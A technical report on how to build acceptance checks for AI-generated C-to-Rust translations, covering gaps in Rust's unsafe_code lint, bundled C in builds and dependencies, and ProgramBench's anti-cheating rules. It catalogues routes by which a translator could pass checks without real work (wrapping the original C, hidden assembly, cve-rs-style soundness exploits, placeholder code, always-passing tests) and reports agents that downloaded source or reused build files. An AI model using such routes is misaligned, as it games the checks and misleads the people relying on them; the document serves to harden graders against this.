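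Since version 1.74, Rust has also let developers set `unsafe_code = "forbid"` in a package's manifest. A workspace, a group of packages that Cargo manages together, can define the setting once for all its members, but each member must opt in with `workspace = true`. A translator could put the ban in the workspace manifest and leave out the opt-ins, and the ban would have no effect.

Conditional compilation creates a similar gap. A crate can apply the attribute only in certain builds, for example when an optional feature is off. The `-F` flag solves this problem, but the compiler still checks only the code that the current build includes. SPHINCS+, the signature library in TRACTOR, has 128 build configurations, and a successful build of one does not rule out unsafe code that appears only in another. The grader has to apply the ban to every configuration it accepts.

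### What the lint rejects

Rust's test file for the lint includes these constructs:

- `unsafe` blocks, including those produced by the crate's own macros
- declarations of unsafe functions, methods and traits
- implementations of unsafe traits and methods
- functions and global variables marked `no_mangle` or `export_name`, and those marked `link_section`.

The ban would have caught C2SaferRust's faulty repair of `dot_or_dotdot`, whose body still needed an `unsafe` block.

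The attributes in the last item can break memory safety in code that has no `unsafe` block. They control the function and variable names that the linker matches when it joins separately compiled code. Rust normally adds a unique code to each name to prevent clashes, but `no_mangle` keeps the plain name and `export_name` sets one the developer chooses.

Rust's *Unsafe attributes* gives an example of a program that crashes on most Unix-like systems, although every line is safe Rust. The program defines a function that always returns 1 and names it `malloc`, after the C function that programs call to request memory. The program may then treat 1 as the address of a new block of memory.

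The `link_section` attribute chooses the part of the compiled program that holds a function or variable. In the discussion of *Add allow-by-default lints for all attributes with unsafe behaviors* (tarcieri, 2021), developers gave two examples of how this can be dangerous. One places a mutable variable in read-only memory, so writing to it is an error. The other places an ordinary number in the table of functions that the system calls at startup, so the system treats the number as an address and tries to run whatever is there.

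### Unsafe attributes and compiler versions

A Rust edition is a set of language rules that each crate selects in its manifest. In the 2024 edition, developers must write the three attributes with the word `unsafe`, as in `#[unsafe(no_mangle)]`, a change proposed in RFC 3325. According to Rust's report on the feature, the old form is an error in the 2024 edition but only triggers a lint in earlier ones.

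The new form makes the risk visible but does not remove it. The draft safety guideline *Assure visibility of unsafe keyword in unsafe code* notes that a correctly marked function can still cause undefined behavior if another function has the same name. A grader that searches the source for the word `unsafe` would miss the old form in a 2021-edition crate, but the `unsafe_code` lint catches both forms.

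Even when set to `forbid`, the lint once allowed `no_mangle`, and until recently it also allowed `naked`, an attribute for functions written entirely in assembly. These functions do not need an `unsafe` block, so a translator could include raw assembly in a crate that forbade unsafe code. *Move logic for emitting UNSAFE_CODE for unsafe attributes to attr parsing* (JonathanBrouwer, 2026) fixed this by making the lint apply to every unsafe attribute automatically. The change arrived in Rust 1.98.0, according to the release notes reproduced in *chore(deps): update rust to v1.98.0* (2026). With an older compiler, a grader needs a separate check for `naked`.

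### Unsafe code from other crates' macros

A macro from a dependency can insert code into the translation during compilation. Since 2018, the compiler has by default suppressed lints in such code, because the developer who uses a macro usually can't change it. Individual lints can be exempted from this rule, but `unsafe_code` has not been. An `unsafe` block from a dependency's macro can therefore compile in a crate that forbids unsafe code.

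Some macros still fail the check. If the code a macro generates tries to switch the lint off with `allow`, the build fails, as a compiler test in Debian's *forbid-macro-with-deny.rs* confirms. The lint may also apply if the macro attaches source positions from the developer's own code, because the compiler uses those positions to decide where code came from. Since the outcome depends on such details, a grader should test it with a small macro crate on the exact compiler version it uses.

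Source code can be misleading, as with the crate *plutonium 0.5.2*, whose macro wraps a function's body in an `unsafe` block and removes `unsafe` from its signature. A security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-gfg9-x6px-r7gr* (2022), warns that the crate hides unsafe code from naive analysis. Plutonium itself truthfully declares `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, because it performs no unsafe operations and only generates them for other crates.

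One remedy is to expand all macros and inspect the resulting code. A grader could also allow only macros from a reviewed list of crates. Lincoln Laboratory's modified compiler should be harder to evade than a text search, because it counts unsafe operations regardless of where the keyword appears.

### C memory errors in safe Rust

A translation that contains no unsafe code can still reproduce a C memory error in another form. Suppose a translator stores all of a program's data in one large Rust array and represents each C pointer as an index into it. The translated `sum_csv` receives the array and a starting index, and reads until it finds a zero.

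If the buffer `1,23` has no terminator, the function continues into the neighboring data and may return 235, as the C code did. Every access stays inside the large array, so Rust's bounds checks never fail. The code has no undefined behavior and needs no `unsafe` keyword, but one part of the program can still read or overwrite another part's data, so a Heartbleed-style leak could remain after translation.

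The lint cannot detect this, since indexing into an array is ordinary Rust. A reviewer can look for a single array passed to most functions, or for functions that take an index without a length. Tests that place recognizable data next to a short buffer can also expose the leak.

### Compiler bugs that safe code can reach

Safe Rust prevents undefined behavior only if the compiler enforces the language's rules correctly, and the compiler has known bugs. The best known is issue 25860, reported in May 2015.

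The bug concerns lifetimes, the compiler's record of how long each reference stays valid. A reference to another reference is valid only if the inner one lasts at least as long as the outer one. When a function takes such a parameter, the compiler lets the function's code rely on this requirement. Because of the bug, a program can convert the function into a function pointer whose type no longer enforces the requirement. The caller can then pass in a short-lived reference and get it back marked as valid for the rest of the program. The program can keep using that reference after the memory behind it has been reused.

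The crate *cve-rs 0.7.0* uses this bug to produce buffer overflows and crashes entirely in safe Rust. The security advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *RUSTSEC-2025-0028 cve-rs* (2025) calls the crate a joke that nobody should use.

Rust's developers have fixed the simplest form of issue 25860, but a full fix was still pending in late 2026. Rust's Project Zero, a plan to remove every known soundness bug in the type system, lists this group of bugs as blocked on a new trait solver, the part of the compiler that works out which types provide which operations. Fixing them also requires a change to how the compiler handles lifetimes.

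Rust's developers enabled the new trait solver by default in nightly builds on August 22, 2026. In *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly*, lcnr (2026) writes that they can fix the remaining soundness bugs once they remove the old solver. Stable Rust had not removed it by version 1.100.1, released on November 27. According to Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes* (2026), version 1.100.0 enabled the new solver only for the orphan check, which decides whether a crate may implement a given trait for a given type.

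An ordinary translation is very unlikely to trigger issue 25860 by accident. *Project Zero* describes the known bugs as obscure and says they have rarely, if ever, affected production systems. In the forum thread *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)?!*, one participant argues that Rust's guarantees were meant to prevent developers' mistakes, not to make untrusted code harmless.

That defense is weaker when a model searches for code that passes a check. The technique is public, and a model required to match C behavior exactly without `unsafe` could copy it. A list of banned dependencies would catch direct use of cve-rs. Catching a copied version would require a reviewer or a run in Miri, an interpreter that detects undefined behavior in the code it executes.

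The compiler can also generate faulty machine code from a correct program. Rust 1.98.0 sometimes put a null pointer where the address of a function should be, which causes undefined behavior (Rust, 2026). Version 1.98.1 fixed this two weeks later. Version 1.99.1 then fixed an error in how Rust handled Boolean values returned across the C interface on common desktop and server processors. A translation can trigger either bug by accident. A grader should record the compiler version used to accept each translation and rebuild accepted translations when a fix like this appears.

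### A safe core with an unsafe wrapper

A complete ban doesn't work for a library that has to replace a C library. Exporting `sum_csv` to C programs requires `no_mangle` or `export_name`, and the lint rejects both, even if the function's body is safe.

The usual solution is to split the translation into two crates. The core crate contains the program's logic and forbids unsafe code. The wrapper crate exports the C functions, converts their arguments and calls the core. For the running example, the two manifests could include these settings:

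```toml
# sum_csv_core/Cargo.toml
[lints.rust]
unsafe_code = "forbid"

# sum_csv_capi/Cargo.toml
[lib]
crate-type = ["cdylib"]

[dependencies]
sum_csv_core = { path = "../sum_csv_core" }
```

The core contains the safe function `sum_bytes`, and the wrapper contains the exported function `sum_csv`. The `cdylib` setting makes Cargo build a library that C programs can load.

Developers could put the core and the wrapper in separate modules of one crate and ban unsafe code only in the core module. Separate crates are easier to check, because the grader can apply `-F unsafe_code` to the whole core. They also prevent the wrapper from accessing the core's private data directly, so the wrapper has fewer ways to break the core's assumptions.

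### How Intel's translator applies the ban

IDEAS, the Intel translator that produced the partly working version of `git`, splits the work between ordinary software and a language model. The software analyzes the C project, chooses the order of translation and decides what context the model sees. The model translates one function, data structure or global variable at a time, or a group of them if they depend on each other.

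IDEAS puts `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of every translated module. If the model uses `unsafe`, the build fails and IDEAS tries again, up to a set number of attempts. If they all fail, it stops and outputs the translation completed so far.

The ban proved easy to satisfy, even in a large program. Arvinte and Cornelius report that translating `git` involved about 4,600 functions, data structures and variables, including a group of 133 that the model had to translate together. No item failed more than four times in a row. Each item cost about 55 cents on average, for a total of roughly $2,500.

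But the model got feedback only from compilation, and a placeholder function compiles as easily as a finished one. Arvinte and Cornelius say this is why the model left file operations unfinished.

IDEAS controls the wrappers more tightly. A tool called bindgen generates the exact function signature that C callers need, and the model fills in only the body. IDEAS rejects the wrapper if its signature differs by even one byte. Where tests are available, it then replaces the C function with the wrapper and runs the combined C and Rust program.

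With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and test feedback, this approach passed all tests for 75 of the 80 projects in TRACTOR's Battery 02, most of which are libraries. A safe core is therefore practical for many small C libraries. Arvinte and Cornelius would discard the wrappers once the whole code base is in Rust, but most libraries with outside users will need to keep them.

### What to check in the wrapper

The core's guarantee holds only if the wrapper passes in valid data. Suppose the wrapper for `sum_csv` creates a 4,096-byte slice from the pointer it receives instead of looking for the terminating zero. `sum_bytes` stops at the first zero, so it will usually return the right sum for a terminated string shorter than that. But if the buffer is shorter than the slice, creating the slice is already undefined behavior. Rust's bounds checks don't help, because they compare each access with the slice's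 false length.

This wrapper passes the same output tests as the good one, and each contains one unsafe operation. The ban on the core passes too. Someone has to read the wrapper, or run it under a tool that detects invalid memory access. For `sum_csv`, a reviewer should check four things:

- The wrapper calls `sum_bytes` and returns its result. In one TRACTOR translation, the wrapper duplicated the safe function's logic and never called it.
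- Its signature matches the C header.
- The slice covers only memory that the C caller has promised is valid.
- The wrapper does not keep the reference after it returns. `CStr::from_ptr` lets the surrounding code choose how long the reference lasts, so the compiler would not object if the wrapper stored it for a later call.

A good wrapper for `sum_csv` needs no loop or arithmetic. A grader could automatically flag wrappers that contain either, though some legitimate wrappers need a loop, for example to convert a list of strings.

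Data structures require more care. In one example from Arvinte and Cornelius, IDEAS generates one function that copies a linked list from C into Rust and another that copies it back. The second function allocates new memory through Rust, so a C caller that released it with C's `free` would cause undefined behavior. The caller might also hold pointers into the old list and miss any changes in the new one.

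The model writes these conversion functions and their tests in the same response. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that the model could write conversions that do nothing useful, or tests that always pass. The grader should therefore supply its own tests for the conversions, including tests of which code frees the memory.

### When the ban rejects legitimate code

A common objection is that the lint also rejects code whose author did nothing dangerous. One example is code that uses *linkme 0.3.36*, a crate that lets different parts of a program add entries to a shared list that the linker assembles. The lint rejects this code because the crate's macro relies on `link_section`.

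*forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word* describes the resulting conflict in a project called rust-tool-base. Files that use linkme need an `allow` attribute, even though the developer wrote no unsafe code in them. Since `forbid` permits no exceptions, the developer sets `deny` for the workspace, tightens it to `forbid` where possible, and gives a written reason for each exception.

The lint is deliberately strict. In the discussion of tarcieri's proposal, one developer argued that an overly conservative lint was acceptable because forbidding unsafe code is optional. That reasoning doesn't apply to an acceptance check, where the ban is compulsory and a false alarm rejects a good translation.

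Still, the linkme case doesn't show that the lint flagged code that needed no review. Wiz's *GHSA-f95p-4cv5-8w8x* describes a memory-safety flaw in linkme before version 0.3.24. The crate accepted list entries that Rust could convert to the declared type but whose memory layout was different. In one demonstration, a program that misread such an entry appeared to have access to 140 terabytes of memory. A developer using the macro could trigger the flaw without writing `unsafe`.

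Most C translations do not need linkme in the core, because an explicit list of entries serves the same purpose in safe Rust. If an exception is necessary, the translator can put it in a small separate crate, so that the core still forbids unsafe code and the reviewer has a limited amount of code to read.

A ban on unsafe code is harder to apply to firmware. Arvinte and Cornelius note that a program can't be translated entirely into safe Rust if it uses assembly or calls low-level hardware libraries. For such programs, a grader has to specify in advance which hardware operations may be unsafe and require the translator to isolate them from the rest of the code.

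## Keeping native C code out of the build

A ban on unsafe code applies only to Rust source, but a finished program contains everything the linker puts into it. C and Rust compilers both produce object files, which hold machine code and a list of symbols (the names of functions and variables that the file defines or needs from elsewhere). The linker joins these files regardless of their source language.

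A translator could therefore keep the C version of `sum_csv`, have the build compile it, and add a Rust function that passes its argument to the C code. This would pass every comparison with the original, even on held-out inputs, because the same C code would produce both answers. The translated program would still read past the end of an unterminated buffer. More tests can't expose this, so the grader has to check how the program is built.

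### Extern blocks

To call a C function, Rust code normally declares it in an extern block, which gives its name and types:

```rust
use std::ffi::c_char;

unsafe extern "C" {
    // The caller must supply a valid, zero-terminated string.
    pub unsafe fn strlen(s: *const c_char) -> usize;

    // Any number is a valid argument.
    pub safe fn sqrt(x: f64) -> f64;
}
```

The compiler cannot compare these declarations with the C code, and a wrong one can cause undefined behavior. Rust's *Unsafe extern blocks* explains that version 1.82 introduced the `unsafe extern` form in all editions and that the 2024 edition requires it. Earlier editions also accept a plain `extern` block. Functions in either kind of block are unsafe to call by default, but an `unsafe extern` block can mark a function as `safe`, which lets Rust code call it without an `unsafe` block.

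The `unsafe_code` lint treats these forms differently:

| Code | Does the lint report it? |
|---|---|
| plain `extern` block, before the 2024 edition | no |
| call to a function declared in a plain block | yes, because the call needs an `unsafe` block |
| `unsafe extern` block, in any edition | yes |
| call to a function marked `safe` | no |

RFC 3484, the Rust proposal behind the new syntax, deliberately exempted plain blocks to avoid many reports about existing code. A crate that forbids unsafe code can declare a C function in a plain block but cannot call it, which narrows the gap. The block can still tell the compiler to link a C library, and a native library can run code when the program starts.

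A grader can close this gap by requiring the 2024 edition for every crate in the translation. For older editions, it can set the lint described in Rust's *Static MISSING_UNSAFE_ON_EXTERN* to `forbid`, which makes the compiler reject `extern` blocks that aren't marked `unsafe`.

Functions marked `safe` are a bigger problem because one crate can declare them and another can call them, and the lint reports only the declaration. A translation could put its extern blocks in a helper crate and call C throughout a core that forbids unsafe code. The compiler doesn't check that the marking is justified, so a translator could mark the original `sum_csv` as safe even though it follows a raw pointer. Rust's compiler test *safe-items.rs* confirms that calls to functions marked `safe` compile without an `unsafe` block in both the 2021 and 2024 editions.

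The grader should scan every crate in the translation for extern blocks, using a Rust parser on macro-expanded code. A text search for `extern "C"` misses blocks that macros generate and blocks that leave out `"C"`, which is the default.

A scan that finds every `extern` block still misses C code that Rust never calls. An executable marked `no_main` can take its `main` function from a linked C file, so the whole program can be C with no `extern` block. A grader can reject `no_main` in ordinary command-line programs, but it also needs to check the build itself.

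### Build scripts

A build script that compiles C runs a C compiler, often through the helper crate `cc`, and prints instructions for Cargo. For example, a line starting with `cargo::rustc-link-lib` names a library to link, and one starting with `cargo::rustc-link-arg` passes an argument to the linker. The script is written in safe Rust, so the `unsafe_code` lint does not flag it.

A pure Rust translation rarely needs a build script, so a grader can reject any package written by the translator that has one. The command `cargo metadata` lists every build script as a target of kind `custom-build`. Searching only for a file called `build.rs` can miss a build script, because the manifest can name a different file.

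The manifest can also contain a `links` key, such as `links = "z"`, to declare that the package links a native library. Cargo uses the key to stop two packages from linking the same library. A grader should not allow the key in the translation's manifest, but checking for it isn't enough, because a package can link C without declaring it.

An acceptance check that refuses build scripts can still let in native C code, because a procedural macro could also start a C compiler. Dependencies need a separate policy because they may have their own build scripts, many of them harmless.

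### A build image without a C compiler

If the build machine has no C compiler, any attempt to use one fails, whatever started it. But Rust normally uses the C compiler's command, `cc`, to start the linker. Rust 1.90 made lld the default linker on x86-64 Linux, according to releases.rs, but Rust still starts it through `cc` by default.

With GCC, a grader can block C compilation by deleting `cc1`, the component that compiles C, and keeping the `gcc` command for linking. It should also delete any other C or C++ compilers. Alternatively, the grader can replace `cc` with a small program that rejects source files and records every argument it passes to the linker.

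This check misses C code that the translator compiled earlier and any C compiler that comes with the submission or one of its dependencies. The second loophole is realistic, since Claude Opus 4.6 has already written a C compiler in Rust.

### Precompiled files

A submission can contain compiled C in object files (`.o`), static libraries (`.a`), shared libraries (`.so`) or Rust's own library format (`.rlib`). The `unsafe_code` lint does not examine these files.

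The grader should identify compiled files by their contents, because a translator can rename them. On Linux, object files and shared libraries start with the same four bytes, and static libraries start with the characters `!<arch>`. For most translations, the simplest rule is to accept only Rust source, manifests and a lock file (Cargo's record of exact dependency versions), plus any data files the original program needs.

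A scan like this misses compiled code that someone has compressed or written out as numbers in a source file. The linker can't use the code in either form until something turns it back into a file, which usually takes a build script or a procedural macro. The file scan and the ban on build scripts therefore work best together.

### Linker directives and an allowlist of libraries

A translation can also link a native library that is already on the build machine by naming it in the `link` attribute, which Rustmax's *External blocks* describes. The draft guideline *Assure visibility of unsafe keyword in unsafe code* treats this attribute as covered by the requirement to write `unsafe extern`. This is true in the 2024 edition, but in older editions an `extern` block without `unsafe` can carry the attribute without triggering the `unsafe_code` lint.

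Compiler flags can add libraries and linker arguments too, which is another reason to discard any Cargo configuration file in the submission.

The grader can examine the final linker command instead of searching for every possible directive. The compiler prints this command when given `--print link-args`, and the grader can compare every library and object file in it with an allowlist.

The allowlist should specify full paths. If it permits the system's math library by name alone, a translator could put the original C in a file with the same name and add that file's directory to the search path. Checking only the shared libraries that the finished program loads would miss static libraries, because the linker copies those into the program itself.

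Even a strict allowlist misses libraries that the program opens by name at run time. Opening a library this way requires unsafe code, so the lint catches it in the core but not in a wrapper that is allowed to use `unsafe`.

### Inline and global assembly

C compilers can output assembly text instead of an object file. A translator could paste that text into a Rust source file, and the build would need no C files, build script, precompiled code or extra library. The linker command would also look normal, because the assembly would end up in the Rust crate's own object file.

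The main ways to include assembly in Rust are the `asm!` macro inside a function, `global_asm!` outside any function, and the `naked` attribute. The `unsafe_code` lint catches all three in Rust 1.98 and later. `global_asm!` doesn't need an `unsafe` block, but Rust's *Enum BuiltinUnsafe* lists it among the constructs the lint reports, and Debian's copy of the Rust 1.86 source already contains a test for it.

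The lint won't work for this in a wrapper crate that needs unsafe code, so the grader should scan the wrapper's expanded source for all three constructs. TRACTOR's first two batteries contain no inline assembly, so a complete ban on it would do no harm there. Some cryptographic code may need exceptions, as firmware does.

### Inspecting the finished binary

The tool `nm` lists the symbols in a compiled program. A grader can build the original C, list its internal functions, and look for the same names in the Rust program. Because Rust normally alters function names, a plain C name outside the public interface suggests that the build includes native C code. It isn't proof, because C2Rust exports many of its translated functions under their original names.

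A translator can also evade a search for C function names by renaming the functions before compiling them or by setting the manifest to strip symbols from the program. The grader can override the strip setting, but it can't undo the renaming. A linker map is more reliable because it records which object file supplied each part of the program, regardless of what the functions are called, but it doesn't reveal assembly inside a Rust crate.

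If a Rust library imports a function that neither Rust nor an approved system library defines, other native code has to supply it. An allowlist of imported symbols can catch this, but the grader shouldn't write the list by reading the source, because the compiler adds calls of its own. The notes for Rust 1.99.1 on Releasebot describe an optimization that can replace a loop with a call to the C function `wcslen`, so a translation could import `wcslen` even though its source never mentions it. A better starting list is the set of symbols imported by trusted Rust programs built with the same compiler.

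Changes to Cargo can also silently break these checks. Rust 1.100.0 changed where Cargo stores intermediate build files, and the release notes recommend locating them through Cargo's JSON messages. A script that searches the old location for compiled C may find nothing and accept every translation.

### Separating exports from imports

Exporting functions to C, as a replacement library must, looks similar in Rust to importing C code:

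```rust
use std::ffi::c_char;

// Export: Rust supplies the body, and C can call it.
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum_csv(buf: *const c_char) -> u32 {
    // Convert the pointer and call the safe core.
}

// Import: there is no body, so the linker must find one elsewhere.
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn sum_csv_original(buf: *const c_char) -> u32;
}
```

The `unsafe_code` lint rejects both exported functions and extern blocks, so it can't enforce a rule that permits only exports. A parser can enforce that rule because a function with a body and an extern block are different kinds of item. In the compiled library, `nm` also shows the difference by marking exported functions with `T` and functions the library uses but doesn't define with `U`.

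For a translation with a safe core and an unsafe wrapper, the rules could be:

- The core contains no unsafe code, exports or extern blocks.
- The wrapper exports only the names in the original library's public header.
- The wrapper contains no extern blocks. If it needs a C system function, it uses a reviewed crate such as `libc`, which declares those functions but contains no C code.
- The finished library links only to approved system libraries.

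These rules still allow the wrapper to call a function pointer that it receives from a C program. Such a call runs C code without an extern block, but the code belongs to the caller rather than to the translation.

Until recently, some libraries had a good reason to keep a little C. Stable Rust could call functions that accept any number of arguments, such as `printf`, but could not define them. Rust 1.99.0 removed this limitation, so a grader that uses that version or a later one no longer needs to allow C for these functions.

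Exported names can also clash with system functions, as in the earlier `malloc` example. Rust 1.98.0 introduced a lint that by default rejects some invalid definitions of basic functions such as `strlen`, and version 1.99.0 extended it to POSIX functions, which are standard on Unix-like systems. Translated code can disable this lint, so comparing the exported names with the public header is still worthwhile.

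### Libc and other system libraries

A rule that no C may run would reject almost every Rust program. On Linux, Rust's standard library uses the C library, libc, for tasks such as allocating memory and writing files. On a typical Linux system, a safe translation also calls the C function `pow` when it raises one floating-point number to the power of another.

For some targets, Rust includes a compiled copy of musl, a small C library, and links it into the program (releases.rs records an update of this copy to musl 1.2.5). The finished program therefore contains many C functions unrelated to the translation. The grader needs to recognize this copy by its path or contents, because a general search for C code would reject every such program.

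Whether to allow other system libraries depends on the project. If the original program used OpenSSL for encryption, the translation may reasonably keep using it, because OpenSSL was never part of the code to translate. One possible rule is to allow only the external libraries that the original used.

This rule fails if the build machine has an installed copy of the library being translated. A translation of libgit2, for instance, could link to the system's libgit2 and call it instead of reimplementing it in Rust. The grader should remove the original library from the machine, including any version installed by a package manager.

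### How ProgramBench forbids wrappers

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a compiled program and its documentation, and asks them to write a new program with the same behavior in any language. Its 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to SQLite and FFmpeg. A similar problem arose in early trials, when some agents downloaded the original source code and a few submitted a thin wrapper around the supplied program.

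The rules now forbid the new program from calling the supplied one, installing the same tool from a package manager, or starting another program that does the work. Agents also may not link prebuilt object files from their workspace without writing new source code. Separate rules prohibit decompiling or tracing the supplied program.

Yang and colleagues enforce these rules mainly by taking away what an agent would need to break them:

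- The supplied program has execute-only permission, so agents can run it but not read it.
- Before testing, the evaluators delete every file whose hash (a fingerprint of its contents) matches the supplied program.
- Agents work without internet access.
- The evaluators compile the original in one container and copy only the finished program into another.

They introduced the separate containers after a simpler method failed. At first they built the original in the agent's environment and had a model write a script to clean up. The scripts often missed caches and build files, especially in C and C++ projects, and agents later found these files. A fresh container should have no old object files to reuse.

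The permission and hash checks depend on each other. The hash check detects only exact copies, since changing a single byte changes the hash. Execute-only permission makes an altered copy hard to create, unless the agent owns the file or has administrator rights.

Before settling on these measures, Yang and colleagues tried allowing internet access and checking for violations afterward. Nine language-model judges reviewed each agent's commands and decided by majority vote whether it had cheated. The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. They disagreed with each other on 40–57% of tasks for these three models.

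Many of the judges' disagreements were about whether an agent was allowed to read the source code of dependencies in Cargo's local cache. In one case, five judges called this cheating and four considered it legitimate. Yang and colleagues concluded that blocking internet access was simpler and more rigorous.

Models can solve some of the tasks despite the strict rules. None of the nine models in the original study passed all the tests for any task, but Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed all the tests for 37 of the 200 tasks by October 12, 2026. Vals AI also uses an offline sandbox and forbids wrappers and reused object files.

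### Applying the same idea to C-to-Rust translation

A C-to-Rust translator needs to read the original source, so the grader has to wait until translation is finished to remove it. The grader can then build the submission in a fresh container, copying in only the permitted Rust files and providing the Rust tools, reviewed dependencies and no internet access. This prevents the build from using C files or object files left over from translation, but not C code hidden inside the submission.

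Deleting files by hash is less useful here than in ProgramBench. A translator with the C source can compile it with different settings and get a file with a different hash. ProgramBench also accepts newly written C, which a C-to-Rust grader has to reject. The checks on extern blocks, assembly and linker inputs are therefore still needed.

The original C program still has to run to supply the correct answers, but the grader should run it in a separate container from the translation, or at least in a separate process. Both libraries define `sum_csv`, so if a test loads them into the same process, the system may direct both calls to the C version. The test would then compare the original with itself, even if the translator had done nothing wrong.

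## Unsafe code and bundled C in dependencies

A translated crate can forbid unsafe code, contain no C, and still rely on both through its dependencies. Suppose the safe core of `sum_csv` uses `memchr`, a popular crate for searching bytes, to find the terminating zero. The search then runs unsafe code inside `memchr`, which the core's ban doesn't cover.

Arvinte and Cornelius write that Rust code is memory-safe if neither it nor any of its dependencies uses `unsafe`. Almost no program strictly meets this condition, because Rust's standard library contains unsafe code. An audit in *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) found 516 public unsafe functions and similar items there. A grader has to trust the standard library for every translation, and so has to decide which other crates to trust.

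### How Cargo silences lints in dependencies

When Cargo compiles a downloaded dependency, it passes the compiler the flag `--cap-lints allow`, which makes the compiler ignore all `warn`, `deny` and `forbid` settings in the dependency. Rust's *RFC 1193*, the proposal that introduced the flag, explains that some crates turn every warning into an error, so a new warning in a later compiler could stop an old crate and every program that uses it from compiling.

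The proposal argues that ignoring new warnings is safe because the compiler would report a real memory-safety problem as an ordinary error. That reasoning doesn't apply to the `unsafe_code` lint, which enforces a policy against code that the compiler otherwise accepts. The proposal lists as a drawback that some crates may rely on lints for memory safety, but describes such cases as rare.

A dependency can declare `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, contain an `unsafe` block, and still compile. The declaration is usually accurate for crates on crates.io, Rust's public package registry, because Cargo normally builds a package before publishing it and enforces the ban during that build. But the author can skip this step, and the build doesn't check code behind disabled optional features. A dependency that Cargo downloads directly from a git repository may never have been built this way.

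According to Rust's lint documentation, the compiler flag `--force-warn unsafe_code` is exempt from the cap, so a grader can use it to get warnings about unsafe code in dependencies too. Warnings don't stop the build, so the grader has to count them, starting from an empty build folder so that Cargo recompiles everything. The grader can instead unpack each dependency and compile it as its own package with `-F unsafe_code`. Both methods miss whatever the lint misses, such as unsafe code that comes from another crate's macro.

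### How much of the ecosystem uses unsafe code

The share of crates that use unsafe code directly has fallen since 2016. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) summarizes early measurements by Ozdemir and by Astrauskas and colleagues. *Fearless Unsafe* (2024) and the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* give newer ones.

| Date of data | Method | Crates using unsafe code directly |
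|---|---|---:|
| July 2016 | analysis of source syntax (Ozdemir) | 29% |
| January 2020 | data collected from the compiler (Astrauskas and colleagues) | 23.6% |
| January 2023 | text search of 103,516 crates (*Fearless Unsafe*) | 20.8% |
| May 2024 | the analysis tool Painter, on about 127,000 crates with significant code (Rust Foundation) | 19.1% |

The methods differ, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The number of crates has also grown, and many of the new ones may not need unsafe code, so the decline doesn't show that established crates have removed theirs.

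The figures are much higher when they include dependencies. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which 29% of libraries used unsafe code directly and around 50% contained it when dependencies were counted. *A Mixed-Methods Study* appears to cite the same research but gives a higher total, with 29% using unsafe code directly and a further 38% depending on crates that did. The difference may arise because a library can depend on a crate without calling its unsafe code.

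In the May 2024 data, 34.35% of crates directly called a crate that uses unsafe code. This figure excludes indirect dependencies, so the share of crates with unsafe code anywhere in their dependencies must be at least as high. A grader that searches only the translator's own files will therefore often miss unsafe code.

Unsafe code in a dependency can also be a sign of C. According to the Rust Foundation, most uses of `unsafe` are calls to code in other languages, such as C or C++. The crate that uses `unsafe` the most gives Rust programs access to Windows system functions.

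### C libraries behind -sys crates

By convention, a crate whose name ends in `-sys` connects Rust to a C library. The guide *rust sys crate* explains that such a crate declares the C functions and tells Cargo how to link the library. A second crate usually adds a more convenient Rust interface. In the guide's example, an image program uses `png-rs`, which uses `libpng-sys`, which uses `libz-sys`. Someone who read only the program's manifest would see `png-rs` and might not realize that the program contains two C libraries.

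Some of these crates link a library that is already on the machine, while others carry the C source and compile it. Rust's *Build Scripts* lists building a bundled C library as an ordinary use of a build script. Gentoo Wiki's *Project:Rust/sys crates* describes four behaviors:

- The crate requires the system's copy of the library.
- It prefers the system's copy but silently falls back to a bundled one.
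- It prefers the bundled copy but can use the system's.
- It always uses the bundled copy.

With a silent fallback, the same translation can compile C on one machine and not on another, even with an identical lock file.

In this way, a translation of libgit2 could bring back C code that it was supposed to replace. Git compresses its stored data with zlib, a C library, and libgit2 includes a copy of the zlib source. A translator might replace that copy with flate2, a popular Rust compression crate. Flate2 can work entirely in Rust, but it has an optional feature that uses the C version of zlib through `libz-sys`.

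Another dependency can turn on the feature even if the translation's manifest doesn't mention it, because Cargo combines the features that all crates in a build request. In *libz-sys 1.1.21*, the environment variable `LIBZ_SYS_STATIC` also makes the crate compile its bundled zlib, as the `static` feature does. Other features in *libz-sys 1.1.29* select zlib-ng, a modernized version that is also written in C.

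Banning build scripts in the translator's own packages doesn't help, because this script belongs to a dependency. Removing the C compiler stops the bundled copy from compiling, but `libz-sys` can still link an already installed zlib. The grader also needs to check the linker's inputs and inspect the dependency tree with every accepted combination of features.

Searching the dependency tree for names ending in `-sys` misses some crates that contain C. The cryptography crate `ring`, for example, contains C and assembly but doesn't have the suffix. Searching manifests for the `links` key finds more of these crates, but not all of them.

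### What the audit tools check

*cargo-geiger* counts unsafe code in a crate and all its dependencies. According to its changelog, it sorts crates into three groups: those with unsafe code, those with none that declare `forbid`, and those with none that don't declare it. The tool misses unsafe code inside macros and probably also code that build scripts generate, according to its known issues. It also doesn't measure C, so a `-sys` crate with a few Rust declarations and thousands of lines of C can have a low count.

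Because of the macro gap and Cargo's lint cap, a dependency that declares `forbid` but hides an `unsafe` block in one of its own macros will still compile, and cargo-geiger can put it in the safest group. Compiling the dependency as its own package, with `forbid` enforced, would expose the block. The developers of cargo-geiger present its counts as an aid to auditing, not as a judgment of whether code is secure.

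Embark Studios' *cargo deny* checks a project's dependencies against license rules and a database of security advisories, and restricts which crates the project may use and where they may come from. The options in Embark Studios' *The [bans] section* also let a grader ban particular features (such as the flate2 feature that brings in C), list the crates that may have build scripts, and reject crates that contain executables or scripts. A grader can use cargo-deny to enforce a list of approved crates, but has to choose those crates some other way because cargo-deny doesn't inspect Rust code for `unsafe`.

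The cargo-vet tool records human audits of third-party crates and checks that someone the user trusts has reviewed each one. It can also import audits from organizations such as Google and Mozilla. The grader has to supply the audit records and the list of exemptions, because a translator that submitted its own could approve its own dependencies.

#### Putting a cost on trust

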